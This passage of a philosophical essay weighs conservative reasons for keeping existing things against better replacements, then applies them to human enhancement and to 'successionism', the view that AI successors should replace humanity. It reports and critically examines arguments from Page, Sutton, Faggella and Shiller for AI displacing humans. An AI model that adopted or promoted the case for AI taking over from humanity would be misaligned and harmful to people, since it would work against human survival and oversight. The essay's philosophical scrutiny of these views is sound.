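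The right margin therefore depends on why we have reason to preserve things. If Quigley is right, it should reflect how painful it would be to sever an attachment and how much we gain from being content with what we have. It would then vary from person to person, and someone who put up with too many faults in a marriage would be too conservative. If Nebel is right, the margin should depend on how bad the loss would be for the thing itself. The bare fact that a thing exists is much less help in setting the margin, since a trinket exists just as much as a cathedral does.

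### When the replacement is far better

Whatever finite margin the town chooses, a good enough replacement will exceed it. With a fixed margin of 3, a new statue worth 14 is enough. With a margin of 1,000, the town would have to melt the old statue once it could replace it with one worth more than 1,010. A conservative of this kind agrees with a maximiser that a sufficiently better statue should replace the old one, but disagrees about how much better it must be.

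That may be acceptable for statues, but it is disturbing when applied to people. The woman in the earlier example has forty happy years ahead of her, and her death would make room for someone else. If we multiply her forty years by a *k* of 10, she is safe from a replacement who would have forty-five happy years but not from one who would have 401. Most people who think it wrong to kill her for the sake of the forty-five years think so for some reason other than the number being too small.

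Pugh and colleagues use an example to show that a conservative may sometimes accept a replacement. A family has an arthritic old dog, Jessie, and a friend offers them a livelier puppy, Sally. They have reason to keep Jessie even if Sally would make a better pet, but perhaps not if Jessie is blind, deaf, very ill and in pain. This example doesn't test how much better a replacement must be, because it makes Jessie's life worse and leaves Sally as she was. It might be kind to put Jessie down even if there were no puppy. A better test would keep Jessie reasonably healthy and make Sally more and more delightful. Many families would never reach a point at which they thought they should swap.

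A margin also fits awkwardly with Cohen's argument about cherishing. If nobody can decide to cherish a thing only until something better comes along, requiring the replacement to be better by at least 3 doesn't change that.

A conservative could reply that promises are similar. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch, you may break the promise to save a drowning child, but you didn't promise to come unless you got a sufficiently good offer. Likewise, someone who cherishes a painting needn't look for paintings that exceed the margin, even if she would give up hers when the stakes were high enough. This is a good account of her attitude, but it leaves open what she should do when she is offered such a painting. A much better painting may also be the wrong kind of thing to compare with a drowning child.

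### Respect that does not trade against amounts

Bader points out that the condition *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*) makes sense only if we can measure the gain and the reason to preserve on one scale. If existing things have a status that we must respect, there may be no such scale. It is then hard to explain how respect could be independent of amounts and still sometimes permit replacement.

Raz's earlier work on practical reasoning suggests an explanation. He held that some reasons are exclusionary: they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A judge with a duty to ignore her friendship with the defendant may not act on it, however close the friendship is. Similarly, respect for a statue might exclude the prospect of a better one as a reason to melt it, while allowing other reasons to count. The town could then melt its statue for water pipes in a drought but not to make a better statue,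 however much better. Dan could burn his opera score to keep from freezing but couldn't let the composer scrape it clean to write a masterpiece.

This is a convincing account of what we owe people. The excellence of the woman's possible successor, however great, isn't the kind of consideration that could justify killing her.

The account is less convincing for statues. Many conservatives would melt the statue worth 10 to make one worth 500, but the account doesn't let them justify this by saying the new one is better. They might appeal instead to the delight it would give millions of visitors. But if that delight counts as a separate reason, most of the new statue's superiority comes back into the calculation. Otherwise, the town has to turn down something that would do people far more good than a few water pipes.

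### Incommensurability and parity

Raz thinks that some options are incommensurable, with neither better than the other. We can distinguish this from equality by slightly improving one of them. Suppose the town compares its statue with a garden it could plant on the same site and can't say that either is better. It then adds a few roses to the plan, which makes the garden slightly better. If the statue and the original garden were equal, the improved garden would be better than the statue, so if it isn't, they weren't equal.

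If the statue and the garden are incommensurable in value, the town does nothing wrong by keeping the statue, and it can say so without specifying how much better a replacement must be. But planting the garden would also be permissible, because incommensurability doesn't favour what already exists. Appealing to incommensurability also changes the original case, in which the replacement is definitely more valuable.

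Incommensurability does give the town a practical reason to be slow to make changes. Suppose it replaces the statue with the garden, and some years later replaces the garden with a clumsier version of the old statue. If the garden is incommensurable with both statues, each exchange is permissible, but the town ends up with something definitely worse than it had at the start. It would have avoided this by insisting on a definite improvement each time. A maximiser could adopt that policy too, without believing that existing things have any special claim.

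Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal, in which case she calls them "on a par". One of her examples compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang thinks one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. A critic could suspect the fallacy of the heap, in which a series of harmless steps leads to a false conclusion, so Chang has to explain why her argument is different.

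If she is right, a range of possible gardens are on a par with the town's statue, and the town needn't replace the statue with any of them. A town that has one of these gardens and is considering the statue has the same freedom, so the range isn't really a margin in the statue's favor. The range also has an upper limit, because a magnificent enough garden would be better than a mediocre statue, just as nearly everyone would rather save the Giotto than the painting on top of it. So neither Raz nor Chang gives the town a reason to refuse a replacement that is clearly much better.

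### A margin that grows with the loss

It seems reasonable for the margin to be larger when there is more to lose. The proportional margin grows with the value of the existing statue, and the rule that adds a tenth of the square makes the margin grow faster. Under that rule, the town would replace a statue worth 10 only for one worth more than 20, and a statue worth 100 only for one worth more than 1,100. Replacements would also become rarer over time. If the town accepted a statue worth 21, it would next need one worth more than 65. If it then accepted one worth 66, it would need one worth more than 501.

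The margin might also need to grow with the number of things replaced. If a town square has ten statues worth 10 each, and each could be recast as a statue worth 14, every exchange passes a fixed margin of 3. But after ten exchanges none of the original statues is left, and people who see little harm in replacing one may still mind replacing them all. A conservative could answer that the square as a whole is a valuable thing with its own margin. This is plausible, but it requires deciding which collections count as things.

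However fast the required margin grows, it is finite for a thing of finite value, so a good enough replacement will exceed it. The only way to prevent this is to make the margin infinite once the loss is bad enough, which amounts to an absolute ban on replacement in those cases. Many people would apply such a ban to human beings, and probably to very little else.

An absolute bar is also hard to apply to risks. If nothing could justify destroying the statue, it is unclear whether anything could justify a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, yet the town takes that chance whenever it hires someone to clean the statue. If the town may take that chance but not a one-in-two chance, we need another threshold, for risk, somewhere in between.

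### Are thresholds arbitrary?

Deontologists, who believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, face a similar problem. Many think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five but permissible to save enough people. Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. Larry Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, also finds strange consequences just below the threshold. If the number of people in danger is one short, endangering another person might make it permissible to kill the innocent person and save everyone else, including the person you had just endangered.

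A town with a fixed margin of 3 could use a similar trick. It may not replace its statue worth 10 with one worth 12. But if it lets the statue corrode until it is worth only 8, the replacement would gain 4, so the town may go ahead. People who protect historic buildings call this demolition by neglect. A conservative can reply that the town should have looked after its statue, and that we should compare the new statue with what the old one would be worth if it had been maintained. This is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on the town's past conduct as well as on the two statues.

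The charge that the line's exact position is arbitrary is less of a problem for conservatives than for threshold deontologists. Threshold deontologists seem to follow a rule up to a certain number and then abandon it, so they have to explain what is special about that number. Under a margin of 3, the town weighs its reason to keep the statue against the gain in every case, and the two balance when the replacement is worth 13. The town has slightly more reason to keep the old statue if the replacement is worth 12.9, and slightly more reason to melt it if the replacement is worth 13.1. It doesn't matter much if nobody can say whether the balance is at 13 or 13.2, just as some men are certainly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

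But the conservative still has to explain why the balance is near 13. A maximiser's threshold is 10, because the new statue becomes better than the old at that point. Sass thinks it would be ad hoc to insist, as a brute fact, that we should keep certain historic things when more valuable replacements are available, and suggests that the strength of a reason may depend on the type of value as well as the amount. This would explain why the cathedral's margin is larger than the office's, but not how large either should be.

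Deontologists can at least start from a firm conviction that we shouldn't kill one person to save five, but the conviction that a town should turn down a gain of 2 is much weaker.

### Caution as a separate reason

In the original case, the town knows the new statue will be worth 12. Real towns have only a sculptor's drawings and promises, and that uncertainty is often reason enough to keep what they have. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the political theorist Alan Hamlin distinguish two ways to defend a conservative disposition. The "nominal" defence, like Cohen's, appeals to a particular value that existing conventions have and planned ones lack. The "practical" defence is, for example, that established conventions help people predict what others will do and coordinate with them. Someone who accepts only the practical defence can be a maximiser.

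In *Analytic Conservatism* (2004), Brennan and Hamlin also contrast conservatives with people committed to a political ideal. Both may have the same ideal in mind, but the idealist thinks value falls so steeply as society departs from it that hardly anything else is acceptable, while the conservative thinks value falls gently. Suppose they agree that the ideal society would be worth 100 and that a revolution has an even chance of achieving it or ending in ruin, worth 0, so that the revolution is worth 50 on average. An idealist who rates present society at 10 will support the revolution and a conservative who rates it at 80 won't, though neither rates present society any higher because it already exists.

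Caution can also lead a maximiser to keep a statue for now even when replacing it is the better bet. Suppose the town's statue is worth 10, and the sculptor wants to melt it down and recast it in an untested alloy. The new statue will be worth 30 if the alloy holds and 0 if it cracks. The odds are even, so the new statue is worth 15 on average. A maximiser who has to decide today will melt the old one. A conservative with a margin of 3 will do the same if the margin applies to averages, because the average gain is 5.

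But suppose the town can test the alloy first, at a cost of 1. If the alloy holds, the town melts the old statue and ends up with 29. If it cracks, the town keeps the old statue and ends up with 9. Testing first is therefore worth 19 on average, compared with 15 for going ahead and 10 for never replacing the statue. With a free test the average would be 20, so the town should be willing to pay up to 5 for the test. Economists call this kind of benefit option value. It depends on the melting being irreversible, since otherwise the town could cast the new statue at once and go back to the old one if the new one cracked.

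If the town tests the alloy and it holds, a cautious maximiser has no more reason to hesitate and melts the old statue without regret. A conservative would probably melt it too, because a gain of 20 is well above the margin, but would be sorry to lose it. If the test had shown that the new statue would be worth exactly 12, the maximiser would still melt the old one, but the conservative would not. People who are reluctant to replace a statue can find out which kind of reluctance they have by asking whether they would still be reluctant if they were certain of the result.

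A conservative may have a reason to delay a replacement even when waiting would teach us nothing. Bader considers a case where the replacement is inevitable and we can choose only its timing. If the town cherishes its old statue, it seems the town should delay. But the new statue is also certain to exist, so Cohen's bias applies to it too. Bader finds it unclear whether Cohen would have favoured delay or been indifferent about the timing.

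A conservative has an additional reason not to rush when the replacement is still optional. Once the town melts the old statue, it has reason to preserve the new one instead. If the town acts too soon and the new statue is disappointing but still worth something, the town can't recover the old statue and has some reason to keep the new one.

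## What would be preserved in preserving humanity

It is less clear what would be lost if humanity were replaced than if a town melted down its statue. The word "humanity" can refer to the people now alive, to a species that continues while its members come and go, to human practices and cultures, or to the capacities that humans value in themselves, such as reasoning, love and making art. The table shows what would happen to each of these in four imaginary futures.

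| | Nobody has more children, but everyone alive lives a full life | Each generation grows up knowing nothing of earlier ones | Humans slowly alter themselves into something very different | Separately built AI takes over as the last humans die of old age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living individuals | Live as long as they would have anyway | Live as before | Survive, if a person can live through the changes | Live as long as they would have anyway |
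| The species | Ends | Survives | Ends, or turns into another species | Ends |
| Practices and cultures | End | Mostly end | Can survive | Survive only if the AI carries them on |
| Valued capacities | End | Survive | Survive or grow | Survive only if the AI has them |

If only the people now alive matter, the childless future involves no loss apart from the distress it causes them. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) comes close to this view. She is a contractualist, meaning roughly that she judges acts by whether individuals could reasonably object to the principles permitting them. She concludes that extinction can be wrong because it would bring pain or death to existing people or cause psychological trauma, but not because it would prevent millions of births or end rational life and civilisation.

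Pugh and colleagues point out that Cohen's conservatism, if it protects individual people, appears to favour extending existing lives over creating new generations. Strangely, a conservative might then be very satisfied with a world of ageless adults who never had children.

Most people want more than this. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, and that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. The last people might care about this because of what they had hoped to pass on. Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably end up favouring its extinction. But someone could also think that the end of humanity would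 be a loss even if the last people were content to be the last.

Preserving humanity might mean preserving the species. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that hearing that human beings are trapped in a burning building is enough to make us try to rescue them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu reply in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016) that the case for rescue is much less compelling if the human beings are permanently unconscious. They conclude that we are moved by the thought that there are persons inside, with capacities such as autonomy and self-consciousness.

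Yet those capacities can't be all we care about either, because other beings could have them too. The same paper imagines a choice between saving humanity and an alien civilisation that is objectively more valuable. The three philosophers think we may save humanity, at least up to a point, because of the history and relationships we share with other humans. They compare humanity to a nation, whose members can owe each other something because of what they have achieved together, even if most never meet.

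In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick describes a case in which humans continue to exist but each generation starts from scratch, unaware of any earlier one. Frick says that the species survives, but "a lot of what we mean by ‘humanity’ is lost". *‘Humanity’*, a paper about extinction, takes this as one sign that people think of humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of the human beings in it.

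### Frick on humanity's final value

Frick compares two answers to why we should ensure humanity's long-term survival. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, as wonders of nature do, and that the appropriate response to this value is to try to sustain humanity.

Suppose there could be either 8 billion people for the next 1,000 years or 1 billion for the next 8,000, and everyone would live for eighty equally happy years. Both futures contain 100 billion lives, so someone who only wants as many happy lives as possible should be indifferent. Frick's answer seems to favour the longer future, because humanity survives 7,000 years longer. If both populations would last for 1,000 years, someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would prefer the larger one, but humanity's final value gives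 no obvious reason to prefer it.

Frick can therefore object to extinction without saying that we must create people so that they can be happy. Many people accept what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that adding a happy person to the world doesn't in itself make it better or worse. This intuition alone makes it hard to see what would be bad about everyone deciding not to have children. On Frick's view, it would be bad because the end of humanity is a loss. People therefore have some reason to have children for the sake of humanity, not the children's happiness, though this reason is presumably very weak when plenty of other people are having them.

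Frick also discusses John Broome's objection that neutrality is "greedy". Suppose that adding a million happy people would in itself make the world neither better nor worse, but would also give everyone already alive a headache. The headaches should make the result worse. But on one natural understanding of neutrality, the result is still neither better nor worse, as if the extra people had cancelled the headaches. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that adding people is neutral, but humanity can have final value whether or not they are right. Someone who thinks that happy lives improve the world could also accept Frick's reason for preserving humanity.

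A more troubling question is whether Frick's view treats people as vessels of humanity, much as Cohen's maximiser treats a statue as a vessel of beauty. A couple who had a child only to keep the species going would have an odd attitude to her. Frick's view doesn't require that attitude, since parents can have a child partly to preserve humanity and then love her for her own sake.

Mogensen mentions Cohen and Frick together as philosophers who think humanity itself is a proper object of conservative valuing, but they want to conserve different things. Cohen wants us to keep particular things that already exist, and his reason doesn't apply to anything whose existence depends on our choice. Frick wants to sustain something that lasts only if new members keep replacing the old, so his reason has to extend to people who don't exist yet. Frick asks why humanity should continue, whereas Cohen asks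 why we should keep something when we could have something better. If humanity's final value comes from capacities that another species could have too, Frick needs something like Cohen's argument to show that we should refuse a replacement.

One could try to combine them by treating humanity as a single particular thing, like All Souls College, which has outlived all its early fellows. But a college has statutes, property and a list of members, and it's less obvious that humanity is one thing in the same way. On Nebel's principle, survival would also have to be good for humanity itself, not only for human beings.

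### When change becomes destruction

Anything that lasts for centuries will change, so a reason to keep it has to allow for some change. Cohen allowed for this in wanting All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". Pugh and colleagues, who quote the line, call a change "organic" if it respects existing value. A change is not organic if it ruptures our sense of sharing a heritage with the thing, though they admit that many cases will be borderline.

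Human nature has already changed in ways that few people regret. Average IQ scores rose over several generations, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has documented a long decline in violence. Pugh and colleagues assume that Cohen wouldn't have objected to either change. They ask whether his view still gives us a reason to leave human nature as it is now, and find two arguments that it does, one from particular value and one from personal value.

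The argument from particular value avoids a difficulty for other opponents of enhancement, who have to explain why traits that blind evolution happened to produce should be specially valuable. Cohen needn't think they are, since his principle would have protected a different nature if we had evolved differently. The argument from personal value appeals to the long biological history we share, which gave us this nature.

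But it is unclear what the argument from particular value protects. As Pugh and colleagues point out, only particular human beings exist, and future humans don't yet have a nature that we could preserve. Unless humanity is itself an existing entity, the argument applies only to changes we make to ourselves. This is a serious limitation, since Cohen's own example was removing envy through genetic manipulation, and Pugh and colleagues think he mainly had unborn children in mind. The argument from personal value does better here, because people alive now can value a shared history that they want their descendants to continue.

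Neither argument rules out enhancement in general, and some enhancements preserve what we already value. Pugh and colleagues imagine Edward, who takes drugs that stop him ageing and give him thirty more years. If his life and his memory are valuable, the drugs conserve them. A conservative who objects that the present human lifespan is also an existing thing worth keeping would have to say it was slightly regrettable when people stopped dying before forty, which hardly anyone believes. In another example, Charles takes a drug to reduce the envy that is ruining his marriage to Charlotte. The drug protects the marriage, which Charles has much better reason to cherish than his envy, even if Cohen might be sorry to see envy vanish from the species.

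The best reply Pugh and colleagues make to the charge that enhancement shows contempt for what we are is that improving a thing differs from replacing it. Charlotte would be disloyal if she left her husband for a less envious man, but not if she wanted him to become less envious. Pugh and colleagues accept that the distinction has limits, since someone who wanted her husband to be different in every respect would hardly be showing love for him. They also think Cohen's view could give us reason to reject a plan to make every newborn child female, even if the results would be better, because the plan would break so sharply with human life as we know it.

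A long series of small improvements is harder to judge. Suppose a town reshapes its bronze horse slightly every year, and after two centuries it has a bronze lion. The horse is gone, even though nobody ever melted it and each year's change may have seemed organic to people who had grown up with the previous year's statue.

Pugh and colleagues accept the corresponding result for humans in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*. They compare the species to a person who remembers almost nothing of her childhood. On one familiar theory, she is still the same person as the child if overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires connect them. Similarly, they think even wholesale changes to human nature could preserve our shared history if they were gradual enough. Partiality to humanity then gives us a reason to resist sudden transformations, but not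 necessarily slow ones.

Cohen would probably disagree, because the man in his example replaces his flesh with artificial parts gradually, and Cohen still found this ghastly. A theory of identity may also answer the wrong question. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* describes the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between whether we persist as the same individuals and what makes our continued existence valuable. A chain of small steps could connect us to distant descendants who had lost our humour, our friendships and our interest in one another, and we might still have reason to regret those losses.

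### Altered humans and separately built AI

Slow alteration of humans and displacement by separately built AI could both end with no biological humans left. If we should preserve the species, the two are equally bad. If we should preserve living individuals, slow alteration may harm nobody, and neither does displacement if the AI waits for the last humans to die naturally. Human capacities would survive in both cases if the AI has them. It is harder to say whether human cultures would survive displacement. Children also come to a culture as newcomers, so AI could in principle take up our sciences and our music. But it would be continuing a history it joined at the very end, whereas altered humans would be descended from the people who made that history.

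The strongest reason for treating the two futures differently is that slow alteration can preserve the continuity of a shared history, while displacement largely breaks it. A conservative might even favour slow alteration as a protection against displacement. *An evaluative conservative case for biomedical enhancement* (2016) starts from Cohen's view and argues that altering our biology may be essential to protect the values underlying our present way of life from external, non-biomedical kinds of enhancement. If AI threatens those values too, we might have to change ourselves to keep them.

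Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, thinks public debate has neglected the first route. "Successionism" is the view that it would be acceptable or good for worthy AI successors to replace humanity. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label hides a larger group. This group rejects displacement by separately built AI but wants humans to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres counts both groups as "pro-extinctionist". Some people want posthumans to coexist with ordinary humans, but Torres finds this "coexistence view" implausible because posthumans would have no use for us and could put our resources to other purposes.

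Several of the people Torres names would probably dispute this description. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that merging with machines is the only way for us to survive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that uploaded minds carry risks but might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations". In these statements, neither man calls for biological humans to die out. Torres's conclusion that they would die out rests on a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and someone could want the technology but reject the prediction.

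The blogger Scott Alexander is a similar case. He wrote that the alternative to aligning AI with human aims is to ban smarter-than-human AI forever, which he called "permanent civilizational childhood". In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres takes him to be a pro-extinctionist, while other readers thought he was willing to let AI run the world for people's benefit. In Torres's own summary of the plan, AI would transform "those who want to be transformed", which seems to leave everyone else as they are.

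Pugh and colleagues would object differently, since they hold that a species that changes slowly enough has not gone extinct in the sense that matters. Journalists and scholars who write about successionism could add that a narrow label is useful, because an argument for handing the world to separately built AI may not support altering humans, or the reverse. But Torres is right that human ancestry doesn't make a posthuman future a continuation of humanity for everyone. If a thousand people uploaded their minds and the uploads then took over the Earth, the other eight billion of us would be displaced without having become anything new ourselves.

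## Whether the excellence of AI successors is a reason to replace humanity

Some people want separately built AI to displace us because they expect it to be better than we are. Stripped down, their argument is:

1. AI minds could be more excellent than human beings.
2. We ought to bring about what is more excellent.
3. Humans stand in the way, because we use land, energy and materials that could support better minds.
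4. So humanity should give way to AI.

Excellence might consist of happiness, wisdom, kindness, creativity or some mixture, and nobody knows whether AI will have any of these. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals, and he has similar questions about consciousness, art and curiosity. Even if future AI passes every test of this kind, making the first premise true, the conclusion still depends on the other two premises.

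### Who wants a successor

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave that name to the intelligent machines he expected us to build. At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection, reported in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism", a prejudice in favour of one's own species, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

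Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an interview in which he asks whether parents would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. On whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That is true, but people who object to being wiped out usually have other reasons.

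Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants us to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in New York, which Sigal Samuel attended for Vox. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and experience kinds of bliss and moral value we can't imagine, we should let it. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel he didn't mind if humans died out, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But few people would accept the survival of their writing as a substitute for staying alive.

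It is hard to say how many people agree. Samuel denies that the view is fringe and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium, though some may have attended without agreeing. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks that only a few people believe AI should take over, but that they hold very influential positions.

Musk may have changed sides on whether AI should replace humanity. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* opens with his August 2014 post hoping that we are not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands control to its operating system.) On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) interpreted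 this to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building AI that tramples us. Torres reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, read the post in much the same way, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk meant a successor species.

The post doesn't say that humans should disappear, and a bootloader normally stays on the computer after it has done its job. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still warns about the risks of AI. On 1 December he said he wanted both humanity and AI to develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). But the hostile reading had a precedent months earlier, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk was not very concerned about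 human survival, so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

### Shiller's argument

None of these remarks is a worked-out argument. The philosopher Derek Shiller gives one, in terms of well-being, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, and that we could fairly easily leave out our vices, cruelty and tendency to fall ill and die. The land and energy that support human lives would then support much better ones. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and devote those resources to artificial creatures.

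His main moral premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if this requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He supports it by comparing it with a principle most people already accept. Suppose we could enjoy cheap energy now by making the planet hotter, and the people of 2200 would then have lives worth 40 instead of 80. Different policies lead different couples to meet and have children, so the people living in the hotter world would not otherwise have existed. If 40 is enough to make life worth living, our choice makes none of them worse off, but most of us still think it would be wrong.

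Shiller infers that our duties to the future must concern how well off people will be, whoever they are, rather than whether particular people are made worse off. But if we should avoid lowering that level of welfare, it is hard to see why we would have no reason to raise it. He adds that nearly every policy with distant effects will do some harm, so we could hardly do anything if only harms counted. Once benefits count as well, choosing human lives worth 40 over available artificial lives worth 80 begins to look like choosing the hotter planet.

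Shiller's proposal is milder than it sounds, since he rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he doesn't say that we have an obligation to do it or that anyone should lose the right to have children.

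Shiller also answers some objections. If a good life needs obstacles, we could give artificial creatures the right number of them, whereas humans would be remarkably lucky to have that number already. Medicine might remove many of our defects, but he expects that to be harder than starting afresh, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He concedes that nobody can manufacture naturalness, but thinks treating naturalness as our chief virtue would be ad hoc. He invites anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable to work out which assumption to give up.

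### From excellence to creation

Scanlon's distinction is a reason to doubt the second premise. If an AI would be a magnificent composer, its excellence might give us reason to listen to its music, learn from it, and protect the AI once it existed. It doesn't follow that we also have reason to build it. Similarly, a couple with two delightful children can fully appreciate them and still decide not to have a third.

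This is a good answer to Faggella, who describes how wonderful an AI's experiences could be and then asks why we shouldn't step aside. It is less effective against Shiller, who appeals to well-being, because Scanlon himself found the idea that we should promote what is valuable most plausible for pleasure and pain. Shiller also claims only that if we are going to leave the planet to someone, we should leave it to those who will do best, provided this requires little sacrifice from us. He doesn't ask us to produce as much well-being as possible regardless of the sacrifice.

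Cohen's objection concerns what we would destroy. Faggella compares humanity to a torch, which matters only because it carries the flame. He therefore treats people as Cohen thought maximisers treat statues, as carriers of something more important. But a person matters as more than a carrier of consciousness, and a greater consciousness somewhere else would not make up for losing him. If AI took over by killing people, Cohen's reason to preserve what exists would apply to every victim, though hardly anyone needs that reason to see that killing eight billion people is wrong.

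Shiller's plan, however, wouldn't kill anyone. It would prevent future humans from being born, and Cohen's principle doesn't cover things whose existence depends on our choice. The principle counts against Shiller's plan only if we treat humanity itself as a particular valuable thing that would be destroyed when its last member died.

A conservative can also accept Shiller's principle and deny that it applies. The principle covers only improvements that require a comparatively small sacrifice from us. Shiller considers whether the last generation would be lonely, but if Frick is right that humanity has final value, the end of humanity is itself a large part of the sacrifice, and so is the disappointment of everyone alive who hopes that people will go on speaking their language or practising their religion. Shiller could reply that the sacrifice is still small compared with the well-being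 of countless generations of artificial creatures. He may be right if we can add up their happiness and compare the total with our loss, but that assumes their happiness gives us a reason to create them.

### Nobody misses out on existing

Nebel's view challenges that assumption. If coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing, then an AI that nobody builds loses nothing, however good its life would have been, while a person killed to make room for it would lose a great deal. We therefore can't justify the killing by saying that the AI would gain more than the person would lose, because on this view the AI would gain nothing by being created.

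The hotter planet raises a difficulty for this view, because nobody there is worse off either. If we should still avoid that outcome, some of our reasons to care about the future don't come from what is better or worse for particular individuals. Nebel can allow for such reasons, because he offers his principle as one source of reasons among others. We might have reason to make sure that whoever comes after us lives well but no reason to make sure that anyone comes after us, so accepting the first reason doesn't commit us to filling the universe with happy minds.

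But it does leave room for Shiller's plan. Suppose a valley can feed 10,000 human children or power 10,000 artificial ones, and the artificial children would have better lives. Neither group exists, so whichever we choose, the other loses nothing. Under Nebel's principle, Shiller can't say that we would be depriving the AIs, but his opponents can't say that he would be depriving unborn humans either. The case for the human children would have to rest on something else, most obviously that people already alive want to have them.

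### Two futures that conservatives can accept

If we could add AI minds without taking anything from humans, perhaps on planets that humans will never use, Cohen and Nebel would give us no reason to refuse. The town with a second load of bronze was in the same position. Scanlon denies that an AI's excellence is automatically a reason to create it, but he doesn't consider it a reason not to. So conservatives can accept the creation of such minds when the minds displace nobody, even if they doubt that we ought to create them. They might still have practical worries, for example that these minds may later want our resources.

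A human population that shrinks by choice is more troubling, and none of the three views rules it out either. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last. After 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, the population would fall from eight billion to about one without anyone being killed. Couples already decide to have one child for good reasons, and most of us think the choice is theirs.

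Frick could object that humanity is worth sustaining, and people attached to humanity could try to persuade others to have more children. Humanity's value and people's attachment to it are reasons to regret the decline and perhaps to try to reverse it. But they are much weaker than the reasons against killing people, and they don't seem strong enough to justify making anybody have a child. It also matters whether people have a real choice about having children. If AI companies bid up the price of land until young people couldn't afford families, the birth rate would fall, but it would be misleading to say that humanity had chosen to step aside.

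Shiller suggests compromising by keeping a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. He doubts that a species' value depends much on how many members it has. Surprisingly, Frick's view may give us little reason to object. If humanity's final value calls for sustaining it but not enlarging it, a village of 10,000 people that lasted a million years might be enough. It would not be enough for anyone who cares about human cultures, since a village couldn't sustain thousands of languages or many orchestras.

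### Is it speciesist to take our own side?

Shiller makes a more careful version of Page's charge against Musk. He warns that creatures attached to their own existence tend to be biased in favour of their own sex, race or species, and says we should do our best to set such biases aside in order to judge his argument fairly.

Bernard Williams answered an earlier version of this charge, made by philosophers concerned about animals, in *The Human Prejudice*. He gave a version of it as a lecture, reported in The Daily Princetonian's *finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002). As Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Williams held that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant. Humans matter more to us, and he thought that was enough. Critics often say that we should care about something less parochial, such as rationality or self-awareness.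 Williams asks why those properties count. If they count because we value them, then being human counts too, since we also value that. Critics who answer that the properties are simply better seem to imagine them "being cheered on by the universe".

Faggella told his audience to ask "the cosmic questions", but Williams would say that there is nobody out there to answer them. Samuel similarly writes that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the universe wants intelligence to spread, but it doesn't refute Shiller, who needs only the claim that it is good for a creature's life to go well. An AI that enjoyed its life would be someone too, and its life would be valuable to it.

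Williams also imagined aliens who are wiser and better than us and conclude that the world would improve if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. He wrote that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?", a line quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011). Grau also describes Williams's comparison of us to a people who defend their culture against outsiders who want to dominate or assimilate them. They don't have to prove that their culture is the best to defend it. Loyalty to a culture is an ethical idea we already understand, and Williams thinks we can be loyal to our species in the same way.

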